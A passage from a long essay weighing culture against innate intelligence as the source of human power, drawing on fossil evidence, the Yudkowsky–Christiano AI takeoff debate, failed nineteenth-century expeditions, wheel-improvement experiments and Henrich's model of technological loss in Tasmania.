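Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that the shrinkage was real and began only about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once they could rely on knowledge held by others in a large society. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such reduction. They objected, among other things, that the fossils and skulls were too unevenly spread through time to support such a precise date.

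Whichever side is right, human power grew while brains shrank or stayed about the same size. Even if brains did shrink, people need not have become much less able. Yudkowsky, in a 2013 paper on machine intelligence, cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ among living people. A loss of 100 to 150 ml is about one standard deviation, so if that correlation were wholly causal and held across time, the loss would lower average IQ by four or five points. Changes in the brain's organisation could easily have offset that effect or added to it.

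### Were early humans more powerful than chimpanzees?

Some evidence supports Chapman's claim that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. People were still few at the end of the last ice age, and living people are less genetically varied than chimpanzees, which suggests that the human population had been small for long periods before then. Technology changed so slowly that most people would have spent their lives using much the same tools as their great-grandparents. An observer who visited Africa 200,000 years ago and again 1,000 years later might have noticed no difference in how people lived.

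Fire is strong evidence on the other side. Hearths and other signs of controlled fire occur consistently in the Middle Pleistocene (roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago). A kilogram of dry wood releases around 4,000 kcal, about twice the minimum a person needs in food each day, so anyone who regularly sat by a fire was capturing far more energy than a chimpanzee, which gets nearly all its energy from food. In the same period, people or their close relatives built wooden structures from shaped logs. Because fire and shafted tools are older than *Homo sapiens*, the species may never have been as powerless as a chimpanzee.

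People also learned to live in places where they previously could not. Hallett and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, reconstructed which habitats people in Africa used at different times. From about 70,000 years ago, people moved increasingly into the forests of west and central Africa and the deserts of the north, and this expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago. Two independently developed reconstructions of past environments gave the same result. The researchers think this flexibility allowed people to settle outside Africa where earlier migrants had failed.

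*Homo sapiens* had made several earlier attempts to spread beyond Africa. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* lists signs of the species in Europe about 210,000 years ago, in south-west Asia about 177,000 years ago and in China between 100,000 and 80,000 years ago. After the later expansion, people were in southern Europe by 46,000 years ago, in high latitudes by 32,000 years ago and in North America by about 16,000 years ago. *Evaluating refugia in recent human evolution in Africa* notes that they had colonised every continent except Antarctica by the end of the ice age. Chimpanzees, by contrast, have never lived outside the forests and wooded grasslands of tropical Africa.

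This expansion does not clearly favour either explanation of human power. Living in a desert or through an Arctic winter requires local knowledge and the skill to make clothing and water containers, which people learn from one another. But people began to spread into new habitats while their brains were becoming rounder, so the dates alone can't show whether better brains or better skills made the expansion possible.

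Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas, including giant kangaroos, mammoths and ground sloths, died out in the thousands of years after people arrived. Researchers disagree about how many of these extinctions hunting caused and how many climate change caused. The climate explanation is stronger in the Americas, where people spread as the ice age was ending. If hunters with spears and fire even helped cause these extinctions, they had far more power over other species than chimpanzees have ever had.

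Chapman's claim is therefore false as stated. The evidence fits much better with the weaker claim that human power was modest and grew extremely slowly for most of the species' history, even though people had brains of modern size. The weaker claim is enough for his main argument, which requires that innate intelligence was insufficient for rapid growth in power, not that early humans were equal to chimpanzees.

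### Yudkowsky's inference from brain growth

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) draws a very different lesson from the same history. He asks whether a machine that improves its own mind would find each further improvement harder, so that its progress soon levelled off. He looks for an answer in the evolution of human brains, where natural selection made one improvement after another, and finds no sign that the improvements became harder to make.

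His simplest argument is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect that if each advance were much harder than the last. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified", because nobody knows whether the two advances were equally large.

A second argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less tissue. If further thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, freeing energy for other things such as the immune system. Human ancestors' brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that extra thinking continued to be worth the energy, and that better ways of organising the brain made a larger one more worthwhile. He thinks most of the difference between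 humans and chimpanzees lies in this organisation, because evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly.

He also uses a standard result from population genetics. A new mutation that increases its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. In a population of *N*, spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent and the time rises to about 26,000 generations, or 650,000 years. If improvements to the brain had begun to bring only tiny advantages, brain evolution would nearly have stopped.

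These arguments make it likely that better brains went on benefiting the individuals who had them, but they don't show that power grew in proportion. Selection favours traits that help an individual leave more surviving offspring than its rivals, even if those traits don't make the species more powerful. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, but the forest as a whole gets no more light when all its trees grow taller. If early humans used their brains largely to outwit one another, brains could have doubled in size while tools hardly changed, which is roughly what the stone record shows before 600,000 years ago. Yudkowsky allows for something like this when he discusses runaway sexual selection, in which being slightly cleverer gives an individual a much better chance of a mate. He also accepts that selection on brains probably became more intense over time, which may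 explain part of the apparent ease of progress.

Yudkowsky takes the cultural explanation seriously. He points out that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, and he warns against counting the benefits of these differences as the power of a single brain. He then considers the argument, similar to Vinding's view, that learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold a species can cross only once. One reply is that humans may be barely over the threshold, since they pass on skills slowly through speech and can't copy them directly between brains. But the first small amount of accumulation might bring most of the benefit. Yudkowsky objects that the printing press and the industrial revolution, which came long after the threshold, seem to have brought bigger gains than speech or writing did.

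That is a good objection to the idea of a single threshold, but it supports the cultural view of human history. Printing made knowledge easier to share without changing anyone's genes. Yudkowsky himself writes that the gains from farming, science and computers all came while people could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He expects a machine to do better because it could improve its mind as well as its tools.

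### Christiano's reply

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano responds to an argument much like Soares's, that a small improvement to a machine might produce a sudden jump in what it can do. He argues that chimpanzee evolution was "not primarily selecting for making and using technology". Chimpanzees need to find food, avoid predators and deal with other chimpanzees, and being slightly better at inventing or teaching helps them very little. Simple changes that would have made their ancestors much better at technology could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. When conditions changed and selection began to favour such abilities, progress was fast because the easy improvements were still available.

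AI developers, in contrast, are trying to make useful systems from the start. Christiano therefore expects them to find the easy improvements early, and expects AI's usefulness to grow more smoothly than human power did. He adds that human intelligence greatly benefits groups, while natural selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know.

In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping hand-axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, and the same brains turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power plants. He concluded that a small change in the design of a mind can open up many new abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting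 for. He also said that building such plants required additional ways of thinking, but no new brain. Those ways of thinking are culture, so his example shows that a general mind was necessary, but not that it was enough.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines at length a weakness in Christiano's own argument. The argument works only if AI developers don't overlook simple, powerful improvements the way evolution supposedly did, but researchers in many fields have overlooked important ideas for years. The post also gives rough probabilities to three possible main reasons why other animals never developed advanced cultural skills: the skills would not have been very useful to them (40 per cent), selection did not directly favour the skills even though they would have been useful (45 per cent), or the skills were too complex for them to evolve (15 per cent). Only the second is close to Christiano's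 explanation, and the post calls his argument plausible but far from fully convincing.

A calculation based on the first of these reasons may help to explain the stone tools. Suppose each learner has a probability *p* of copying a skill correctly, and the skill is lost at the first failure. On average, it will last for 1/(1 − *p*) generations of learners, counting the one that fails. That is 10 generations at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. A modest improvement in learning or teaching can therefore greatly increase how long a skill survives, and the longer it survives, the more likely it is that someone will improve it. Toolmaking could have become much more complex about 600,000 years ago without a comparable leap in anyone's ability to solve problems alone. But accurate copying doesn't itself produce improvements, and they came very slowly for most of the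 next 600,000 years.

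## Stranded explorers and inventions nobody understood

Nobody knows whether people 200,000 years ago were innately as able as people today. Comparisons between people of the nineteenth century largely avoid this problem. Several European and American expeditions then ran out of food in places where local people were raising families. There is no good reason to think the explorers were less intelligent than the locals, but they lacked local knowledge, so their experience gives some idea of how far intelligence can replace it.

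### Three expeditions

*The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016) retells the story of Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition as part of an argument about AI. In 1846 sea ice trapped his two British ships near King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. Franklin was on his fourth Arctic journey and his ships were well supplied, but all 129 men died. The Netsilik Inuit, who lived in the area, thought the island was rich in resources. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903 and survived because the Netsilik taught him many of the skills he needed.

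Those skills would have been hard to guess. To make winter clothes, people hunted caribou, then stretched, scraped and moistened the skins, stretched them again, and sewed them into parkas that held heat but let moisture out. They wore three layers of stockings, each of a different design, inside two kinds of boots. A snow house had to stay above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, and its walls had to stay near freezing so they didn't melt. No single discovery would have saved Franklin's crews, because they needed most of these skills at once.

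In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing Australia. Local Aboriginal people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern with hard spore cases that look like seeds. Levy writes that the explorers regarded these people as inferiors, refused further help and began to gather their own nardoo. They ground it and mixed the powder with water, as they had seen others do, but they did not roast it first. This satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths. Their companion John King lived with the Yandruwandha people, who fed him until a rescue party came. King is a closer comparison than Amundsen because he belonged to the same expedition, though he was younger than the two who died.

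The rainforest of Darien, in Panama, is arguably a fairer test of human ingenuity than harsh places like the Arctic and the Australian interior, because it is full of food that primates can eat, and howler and spider monkeys thrive there. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men into it to look for a canal route, ignoring the advice of the local Cuna people. Many of the men were experienced in rough country, but when their fishhook broke they couldn't make another that worked, and they also failed to make usable spears, fish traps or canoes. Most of them lived on palm nuts, which dissolved their teeth, and they repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a deadly toad.

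The separated groups once fired guns into the air to find each other, but nobody heard the shots. The Cuna used drums, whose low notes carry much further through forest. Six men had died by the time a British survey party, with Cuna guides and canoes, found the rest.

### Why the expeditions are weak tests

Franklin's men were in no condition to experiment. When the survivors abandoned the ships in April 1848, 24 men were already dead, and many of the other 105 were probably ill. Even the Netsilik might have struggled to feed so many extra people, since they lived in small groups that moved with the game. Amundsen had only six men with him, good supplies, and plenty of time to learn. Smaller numbers and better health therefore helped his party survive, as did Netsilik teaching.

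Burke, Wills and Strain's men were also already hungry when they began to improvise, and a starving person can't safely test unknown plants. The local people's knowledge had built up over many generations. The expeditions show that able people could not reinvent it within months under terrible conditions, but they don't show what a healthy group could do in twenty years. Levy may well be right that no one could ever come up with all the innovations needed, but three disasters are not enough evidence to establish that.

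Writers also choose these cases because the explorers failed, and a list of failures can't show how often ingenuity is enough. In 1743 four Russian hunters were stranded on an island in Svalbard with very little equipment, and three of them survived for six years until a ship found them. Their survival is consistent with the cultural view, because they came from the White Sea coast, where people had long hunted in the Arctic, and so brought useful knowledge with them. A fairer test would include every stranded party, with a record of what its members already knew.

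Ships, compasses and preserved food had carried Franklin's crews thousands of miles, a journey the Netsilik could not have made. The explorers did not lack culture in general, but what they had learned gave them a great deal of power at sea and very little on the ice. Despite their weaknesses as tests, all three cases fit poorly with the prediction that clever people will fairly quickly reinvent whatever they need.

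### Techniques that work for unknown reasons

Burke and Wills had little chance of noticing their mistake. Each meal filled them up, and a vitamin deficiency takes weeks to develop. Anthropologists call a technique causally opaque if it works but its users can't say why. For example, traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize. The alkaline ash releases niacin, a vitamin the body could not otherwise get from the maize, and so prevents a disease called pellagra. Cooks told researchers that adding the ash was just their custom. Levy adds that many food taboos protect people who don't know what the taboos are for.

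When people don't understand why a technique works, it can be wise to copy every step. Levy describes an experiment in which an adult pulled in sweets using a rake with its tines pointing down, so many sweets slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and used its solid edge, while children tended to copy the inefficient method. Copying so faithfully didn't help the children, but it would have led someone learning to prepare nardoo to roast it, even without knowing why.

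Bows are hard to understand for a different reason, which is that their parts affect one another. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, point out that adjusting the string to make the arrow faster may also make the bow vibrate more and work worse overall. *Cultural evolution*, a 2021 commentary in *Current Biology*, discusses a study of what Hadza hunters, who still live by foraging, understand about their bows. The results suggest that people can develop sophisticated technology without fully understanding it. But not fully understanding a technology is different from not understanding it at all, and interviews with living hunters can't show how their ancestors arrived at the design.

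### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment that followed a device as it improved. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that they could set at any of 12 positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. Two properties determined the speed:

- **Moment of inertia.** A wheel is easier to spin when its weights are close to the axle.
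- **Centre of mass.** A wheel starts faster when its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side.

The best wheel was a compromise, because moving a weight outwards to improve the start also makes the wheel harder to spin.

The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Part of each student's pay depended on how well the next student did. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

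Across 14 chains, the wheels' average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. That cut the descent from about 29 seconds to about 25, and the fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23. The students' understanding did not improve. Their average score was 4.60 out of ten in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, while guessing would give about 3.3.

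In another 14 chains, students also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as wheels in the other chains, and understanding again barely changed, though it was slightly better in the last generation. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties. Another 32 received a theory about one property, and they understood that property better than students with no theory did but understood the other one worse. Students who read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see how an off-centre wheel performed.

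Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, examined this effect by giving 160 people theories of different quality and another 40 people none. After five attempts, nobody in the group without a theory had worked out both properties, while 45 per cent of those who received the correct theory could state it. But 30 per cent of those who received a misleading theory still believed it after testing wheels themselves. They had tried as many different wheels as everyone else, but mostly ones that fitted the theory. The paper gives the example of early jet engines, whose engineers had to use heavier, more expensive and less reliable steel because they had chosen a poor place to attach the turbine blades. They took almost a decade to find the simple solution.

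People can therefore inherit mistakes as well as improvements. They can also inherit understanding that they would not have reached alone, at least not within five attempts. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the hypothetical example of people who put hawk feathers on their arrows because hawks fly fast. Someone later realises that the feathers work because they form a spiral, and that twisted turkey feathers would work even better. On this view, explanations can accumulate as tools do, which makes the contrast between culture and reasoning less sharp.

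Intuition also guided the students in Lille, who favoured arrangements with the centre of mass in the useful area. Derex and his colleagues accept that this intuition sped up the improvement. In the press release *Can technology improve even though people* (2019), Robert Boyd, one of those colleagues, says only that intelligence is important for human adaptation, "but it is not enough".

### Reasoning about cause and effect

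The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a larger role. In Levy's summary, Pinker argues that humans have spread to almost every environment because they alone occupy the "cognitive niche". Other animals have abilities suited to particular problems, while humans have a general intelligence that can deal with new ones. A deer's defences evolve over many generations, but a hunter who understands how deer behave can design a trap in an afternoon. Pinker also gives culture a role, since he thinks intelligence, cooperation and language evolved together and that knowledge is more valuable when people can share it. He and Boyd disagree mainly about whether technology improves because people understand causes or because they keep whatever happens to work.

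Levy calls Pinker's view the Martian model, after the film in which an astronaut stranded on Mars survives through scientific ingenuity. The name fits the view imperfectly, because the astronaut depends on botany and chemistry he learned from other people.

In *The elephant in the room*, the psychologists Osiurak and Reynaud argue that research on cumulative technology has concentrated on teaching and imitation and neglected technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave. *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* goes further and claims that people need some causal understanding even to copy someone else's use of a tool, which would mean that copying and reasoning are not really alternatives.

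The Lyon group also found a possible flaw in the wheel experiment. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak's account of the work, explains that the students in Lille could answer "no difference" for each pair of wheels, but this answer was always wrong. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time, which would limit their scores to about 6.7 out of ten and make a rise in understanding harder to detect. This limit would not hide the rise completely, since the average score was only about 4.5.

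Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, rebuilt the wheel and used new tests without that answer. This time understanding rose as the wheels got faster. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, gave participants only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. Speed and understanding both rose again, and the designs gradually became more alike. The researchers infer that people used technical reasoning to reconstruct what they could not copy.

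A third group repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, measured understanding in two ways. Scores for comparing pairs of wheels rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. Participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

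| Experiment | Measure of understanding | Change over the generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lille, 2019 | Ten pairs of wheels, with "no difference" as a possible answer | None |
| Lyon, 2021 | Two tests of 24 questions, without that answer | Rose |
| Gothenburg, 2024 | Ten pairs of wheels, without that answer | Rose slightly |
| Gothenburg, 2024 | Quality of written theories | Rose until the fourth generation |

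The wheels got faster in all three cities, so the disagreement is only about whether people's understanding improved too, and much of it depends on how understanding was tested. Even where understanding rose, it may not have caused the faster wheels, since someone who inherits a good wheel may come to understand it better by experimenting with it.

### Taking cause and effect out of the task

Saral and colleagues dealt with this problem by varying whether reasoning could help. They ran two online experiments with 450 people each, again in chains of five, and compared three versions of the task. In one version, participants saw a simulated wheel roll down a track. In another, they saw only four sliders, but each setting paid what the matching wheel would have paid. In the third, they saw the same sliders, but the computer had assigned the payments to the settings at random. These participants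 had nothing to understand and could only try settings and keep the ones that paid well.

Payments still rose over the generations in the random version, by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment and 1 penny in the second (the maximum for one attempt was 40 pence). So a design can improve without anyone understanding it, at least in this task. The Lyon and Gothenburg results don't contradict this, because understanding can rise with performance without being necessary for it.

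But reasoning clearly helped. In the first experiment, participants using sliders earned about 11 pence more per attempt when the payments followed a pattern than when they were random. Part of this lead was luck, since many people began with symmetrical settings, which happened to pay well. The second experiment removed that advantage by making one weight heavier and rewarding slow wheels instead of fast ones. The lead shrank to about 4 pence and came mostly from the first three generations. By the end of those generations, participants had found the promising region, but small changes there often produced a wheel that didn't roll and paid nothing. Their idea of what worked was now too rough to help much.

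People who watched the wheel did no better than people who used the sliders with the same payments. This is evidence against Osiurak's claim that reasoning about physical objects is especially important, but it comes from only one rather artificial device.

None of these experiments can show how much innate intelligence contributed. The participants were adults, many with years of schooling, and Högberg and colleagues suspect that some of the participants' intuitions came from physics lessons. Each chain also had 25 attempts in total. Some children opened the three-stage puzzle box alone, which suggests that one person with 25 attempts might have done just as well as a chain.

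The wheel is also a poor model of invention. Participants adjusted a device that someone else had designed, and it had a best possible setting. Saral and colleagues suggest that creating a new technology, for instance by combining parts of existing ones, may take more reasoning than improving an old one. Pinker's view may be strongest for this kind of invention, which the experiments hardly test.

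Saral and colleagues expect that once reasoning has found the obvious improvements to an existing design, further progress will depend more on lucky changes. Someone has to make such a change, notice that it works and pass it on. Their chains had only one person in each generation, so a single careless participant could lose a good design. Such a loss is less likely in a collective brain of many connected people.

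## Tasmania: technology lost on an isolated island

Unlike Franklin's crews and the other stranded explorers, who had at most a few years to learn how to live in a strange place, the people of Tasmania had about 10,000 years in a place they knew well, but without contact with anyone else. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had the simplest toolkit of any people then known. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made tools that the Tasmanians of that time no longer made.

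There is no good reason to think that the Tasmanians were less able than other people. Their ancestors were neighbours of the Aboriginal people of southern Australia until the sea divided them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, cites evidence that genetic drift had since produced very little difference between the two groups. Yet the mainlanders had a far larger toolkit. Henrich's explanation is that a small, isolated population has too few learners to keep its most difficult skills, however clever each learner is.

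### Tools that disappeared

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, across a plain that now lies under the Bass Strait. The rising sea cut the island off between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the strait is now about 200 km wide. At the time of European contact, the Tasmanians made only about 24 kinds of item. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these items and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, barbed spears, several kinds of net and sewn bark canoes.

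The Tasmanians may have lacked some tools because their ancestors never had them, rather than because they lost them. The evidence of loss is best for bone tools, which people in Tasmania were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Stone tools improved over the same period. They became smaller and finer, and their makers brought stone from farther away.

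The Tasmanians may have lost warm clothing along with bone tools. Wear on similar tools suggests that people used some of them to make clothes, and the early Tasmanians had lived through the coldest part of the last ice age. Later Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and spread grease or ochre on their bare skin, while people in southern Australia wore possum-skin cloaks. The loss of warm clothing is inferred, because clothes rarely survive in the ground. An old claim that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire is probably wrong, at least for some groups.

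### Whether giving up fish was a loss

By one estimate, fish supplied about 21 per cent of the meat Tasmanians ate between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago. By 3,800 years ago, fish bones had disappeared from sites all over the island. European visitors wrote that the Tasmanians were astonished to see the visitors catch so many fish, and disgusted at the thought of eating any.

Some archaeologists think that giving up fish was a sensible choice for people with plenty of seals and seabirds. Everett Bassett argued in 2004 that the Tasmanians may never have fished at all, because the fish found at Rocky Cape are of sizes and types that could have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that seal bones continue into the later layers and fish bones do not. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on whether the Tasmanians once fished, since never taking up fishing beside a cold sea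 would be as puzzling as giving it up. But whether they ever fished matters for the claim that power can fall, because people who never fished had no fishing skills to lose.

Henrich disputes the idea that the Tasmanians made a sensible choice by comparing them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. These groups lived in a similar climate about ten degrees farther south, and they too ate seals, birds and shellfish. But they also fished with lines, nets and barbed spears, hunted with bows, and sewed capes, leggings and moccasins, so climate alone can't explain the Tasmanian toolkit. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they traded styles and techniques with larger groups to the north. The comparison doesn't show that every Tasmanian choice was bad, however. People who stopped fishing because other food was easier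 to get would have lost a skill but very little power.

The anthropologist Wendell Oswalt scored the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples by their number of parts. The Tasmanians tied for the lowest score with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described losses of technology elsewhere in the Pacific. The people of the Torres Islands must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by his time they had only bamboo rafts too flimsy for fishing, although they had the materials to build something better.

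### Henrich's model

Henrich's model follows one skill, such as making nets, from generation to generation. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most of them do worse than that expert, but a few do better, through luck or experiment. The model has three quantities:

- *N* is the number of learners who share the same pool of experts.
- *a* is the gap between the expert's skill and the most common result among learners.
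- *b* is the spread of the results, which is wide when learners make very different mistakes and guesses.

Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The average of this curve lies 0.577*b* above its most common value, so the average learner falls short of the expert by *a* − 0.577*b*. The best of *N* people on such a curve is typically *b* ln *N* better than their average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each generation therefore gains *b* ln *N* by copying the best person instead of an average one, and loses *a* − 0.577*b* by copying badly:

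change in average skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The skill holds steady when the change is zero. Solving for *N* gives the critical number of learners:

critical *N* = e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

Suppose *a* is nine times *b*. The critical number is then e^8.423, or about 4,550. With 4,000 learners, ln *N* is 8.294 and the average skill falls by 0.13*b* in each generation. With 40,000 learners, ln *N* is 10.597 and it rises by 2.17*b*. An easier skill can survive in a much smaller group:

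| Learners | Change per generation, harder skill (*a* = 9*b*) | Change per generation, easier skill (*a* = 7*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | −1.74*b* | +0.26*b* |
| 4,000 | −0.13*b* | +1.87*b* |
| 40,000 | +2.17*b* | +4.17*b* |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 people at European contact, which may be too low. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 1,000. He then subtracts people too old to learn anything new. In a population of that size, a hard skill would decline while an easier one kept improving. That fits Tasmania, where stone tools became finer as bone tools disappeared.

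Henrich's model also offers a reason why lost skills did not come back. People may reinvent a skill many times, but with too few learners each reinvention fades before it can spread and improve. If chance alone had removed fishing or bone tools, someone should have reinvented them in the next few thousand years and others should have copied them.

The learners in the large and small populations are identical, so the model shows how two equally intelligent groups could end up with very different technology. Innate intelligence still matters, because *a* and *b* depend partly on how people's minds work. A tenfold increase in learners adds only 2.3*b* to the change per generation, and a population of better learners could gain as much by lowering *a* by the same amount. But if people could copy a skill exactly, as one AI system can copy another, both *a* and *b* would be zero and the skill would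 never improve by this route.

Henrich had no measurements of *a* or *b* for any Tasmanian tool, so the ratio of nine is only an illustration. The result is also very sensitive to that ratio. Raising it from nine to ten increases the critical number from 4,550 to about 12,400. If *a* and *b* stay fixed, a declining skill never stops declining. Henrich avoids this by assuming that people eventually settle on simpler tools, which are easier to copy.

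### From one skill to a collective brain

The model is a very simple version of the collective brain, with one skill to improve and no separate ideas to recombine. Henrich later developed the idea into a general account of human success in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. Clarke and Heyes (2016), who reviewed the book in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, are sympathetic to his general view that humans owe their success to accumulated culture and not to individual cleverness.

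If bigger populations produce more technology, and better technology feeds more people, population and technology should reinforce each other. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger describe this feedback in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (2009), which the economist Michael Kremer had already built into a model of long-run growth. They use "Tasmanian effect" to mean the loss of complex technology in small populations through chance or incomplete teaching.

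### Fishing tools in the Pacific

Islands are good places to test the model because the sea limits contact between populations. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten island peoples of the Pacific. They used records from around the time of early European contact and looked only at tools for getting food from the sea. They scored each tool by its number of working parts, according to a column about the study by the science writer Matt Ridley. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Islands with more people had more kinds of tools and more complex ones.

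The sample included only ten societies, and Hawaii's population of 275,000 was far larger than that of most islands in the region. Causation may also run the other way, since good fishing tools can support a larger population. Kline and Boyd measured contact with other islands only roughly, rating each group's rate of contact as low or high. Two earlier tests on continents found no effect of population size, but Kline and Boyd argue that these were not proper tests of the theory because they did not measure contact.

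Farmers and herders show a similar pattern. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* compared 40 small-scale food-producing societies. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the tools' total number of parts. Population size remained the only significant factor after the researchers allowed for the risk of food supplies failing.

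### Groups in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can fix group size and so rule out the possibility that technology changed the population. Maxime Derex and three colleagues did this in 2013 with groups of two to 16 people. They showed each group how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex tool that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Participants could see how well others had done and choose whom to copy. According to *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and lose the complex one for good.

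This is a close laboratory match for the loss that Henrich proposed in Tasmania, and only group size differed between conditions. But the experiment lasted one session of a computer game, and the experimenters gave participants the complex design. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that the experiment tests whether groups can keep a complex technology, not whether technology becomes more complex.

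In Tonga, Adrian Bell followed women who were learning a difficult weaving technique and used their results to estimate the model's *a* and *b*. According to Henrich and his co-authors, the women's skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and losses were quite plausible if the teachers were not skilled enough. Tongan weavers had in fact lost this technique after European contact and had begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

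### The case against population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject Henrich's account of Tasmania. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that making one is easy, because it only requires breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After they gave up bone points, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, mined ochre, and passed on many songs, dances and stories. Most of these are harder to learn than making a bone point. If a population with fewer learners loses its hardest skills first, bone points should have been among the last things the Tasmanians stopped making.

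This is a serious objection, and Henrich and his co-authors answer it only in part. They argue that archaeologists should consider the whole set of skills that a tool belonged to. A bone point is simple, but sewing a warm garment with one may not be. They leave the rest of the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper and say that little in the theory depends on this one case. Vaesen and his colleagues also call the Tasmanians' boats seaworthy, while Henrich in 2004 described the same boats as crude rafts of limited use, which women sometimes pulled along by swimming beside them.

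The critics also doubt that people learn as the model assumes. In their simulations, population size has no effect if learners copy only a parent or only the most common method, and several studies report that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had partly anticipated this objection. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is multiplied by *p*, but the critical number of learners stays the same unless *p* is zero. Field studies suggest that *p* is not zero. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, people say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys and young men also learn from great elephant hunters.

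The critics also argue that a loss of skill need not lead people to adopt simpler technology. Suppose a fishing village loses some of its people and its nets now catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. Henrich expects the villagers to switch eventually to something simpler, but they could also practise more, trade, or accept the smaller catch, since they have fewer people to feed. Henrich and his co-authors answer that many tools don't get worse gradually. If a bow maker forgets how to make the string, the bow doesn't work at all.

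### Risk and the problem of counting learners

Vaesen and his colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only Kline and Boyd's study and one that Collard co-wrote on small-scale food producers supported population size. In four of the others, toolkits varied only with environmental risk. Where a failed hunt is more dangerous, people seem to make more elaborate and reliable tools. Even the two supportive results may have another explanation, because larger societies have more specialists, who can spend longer mastering one craft.

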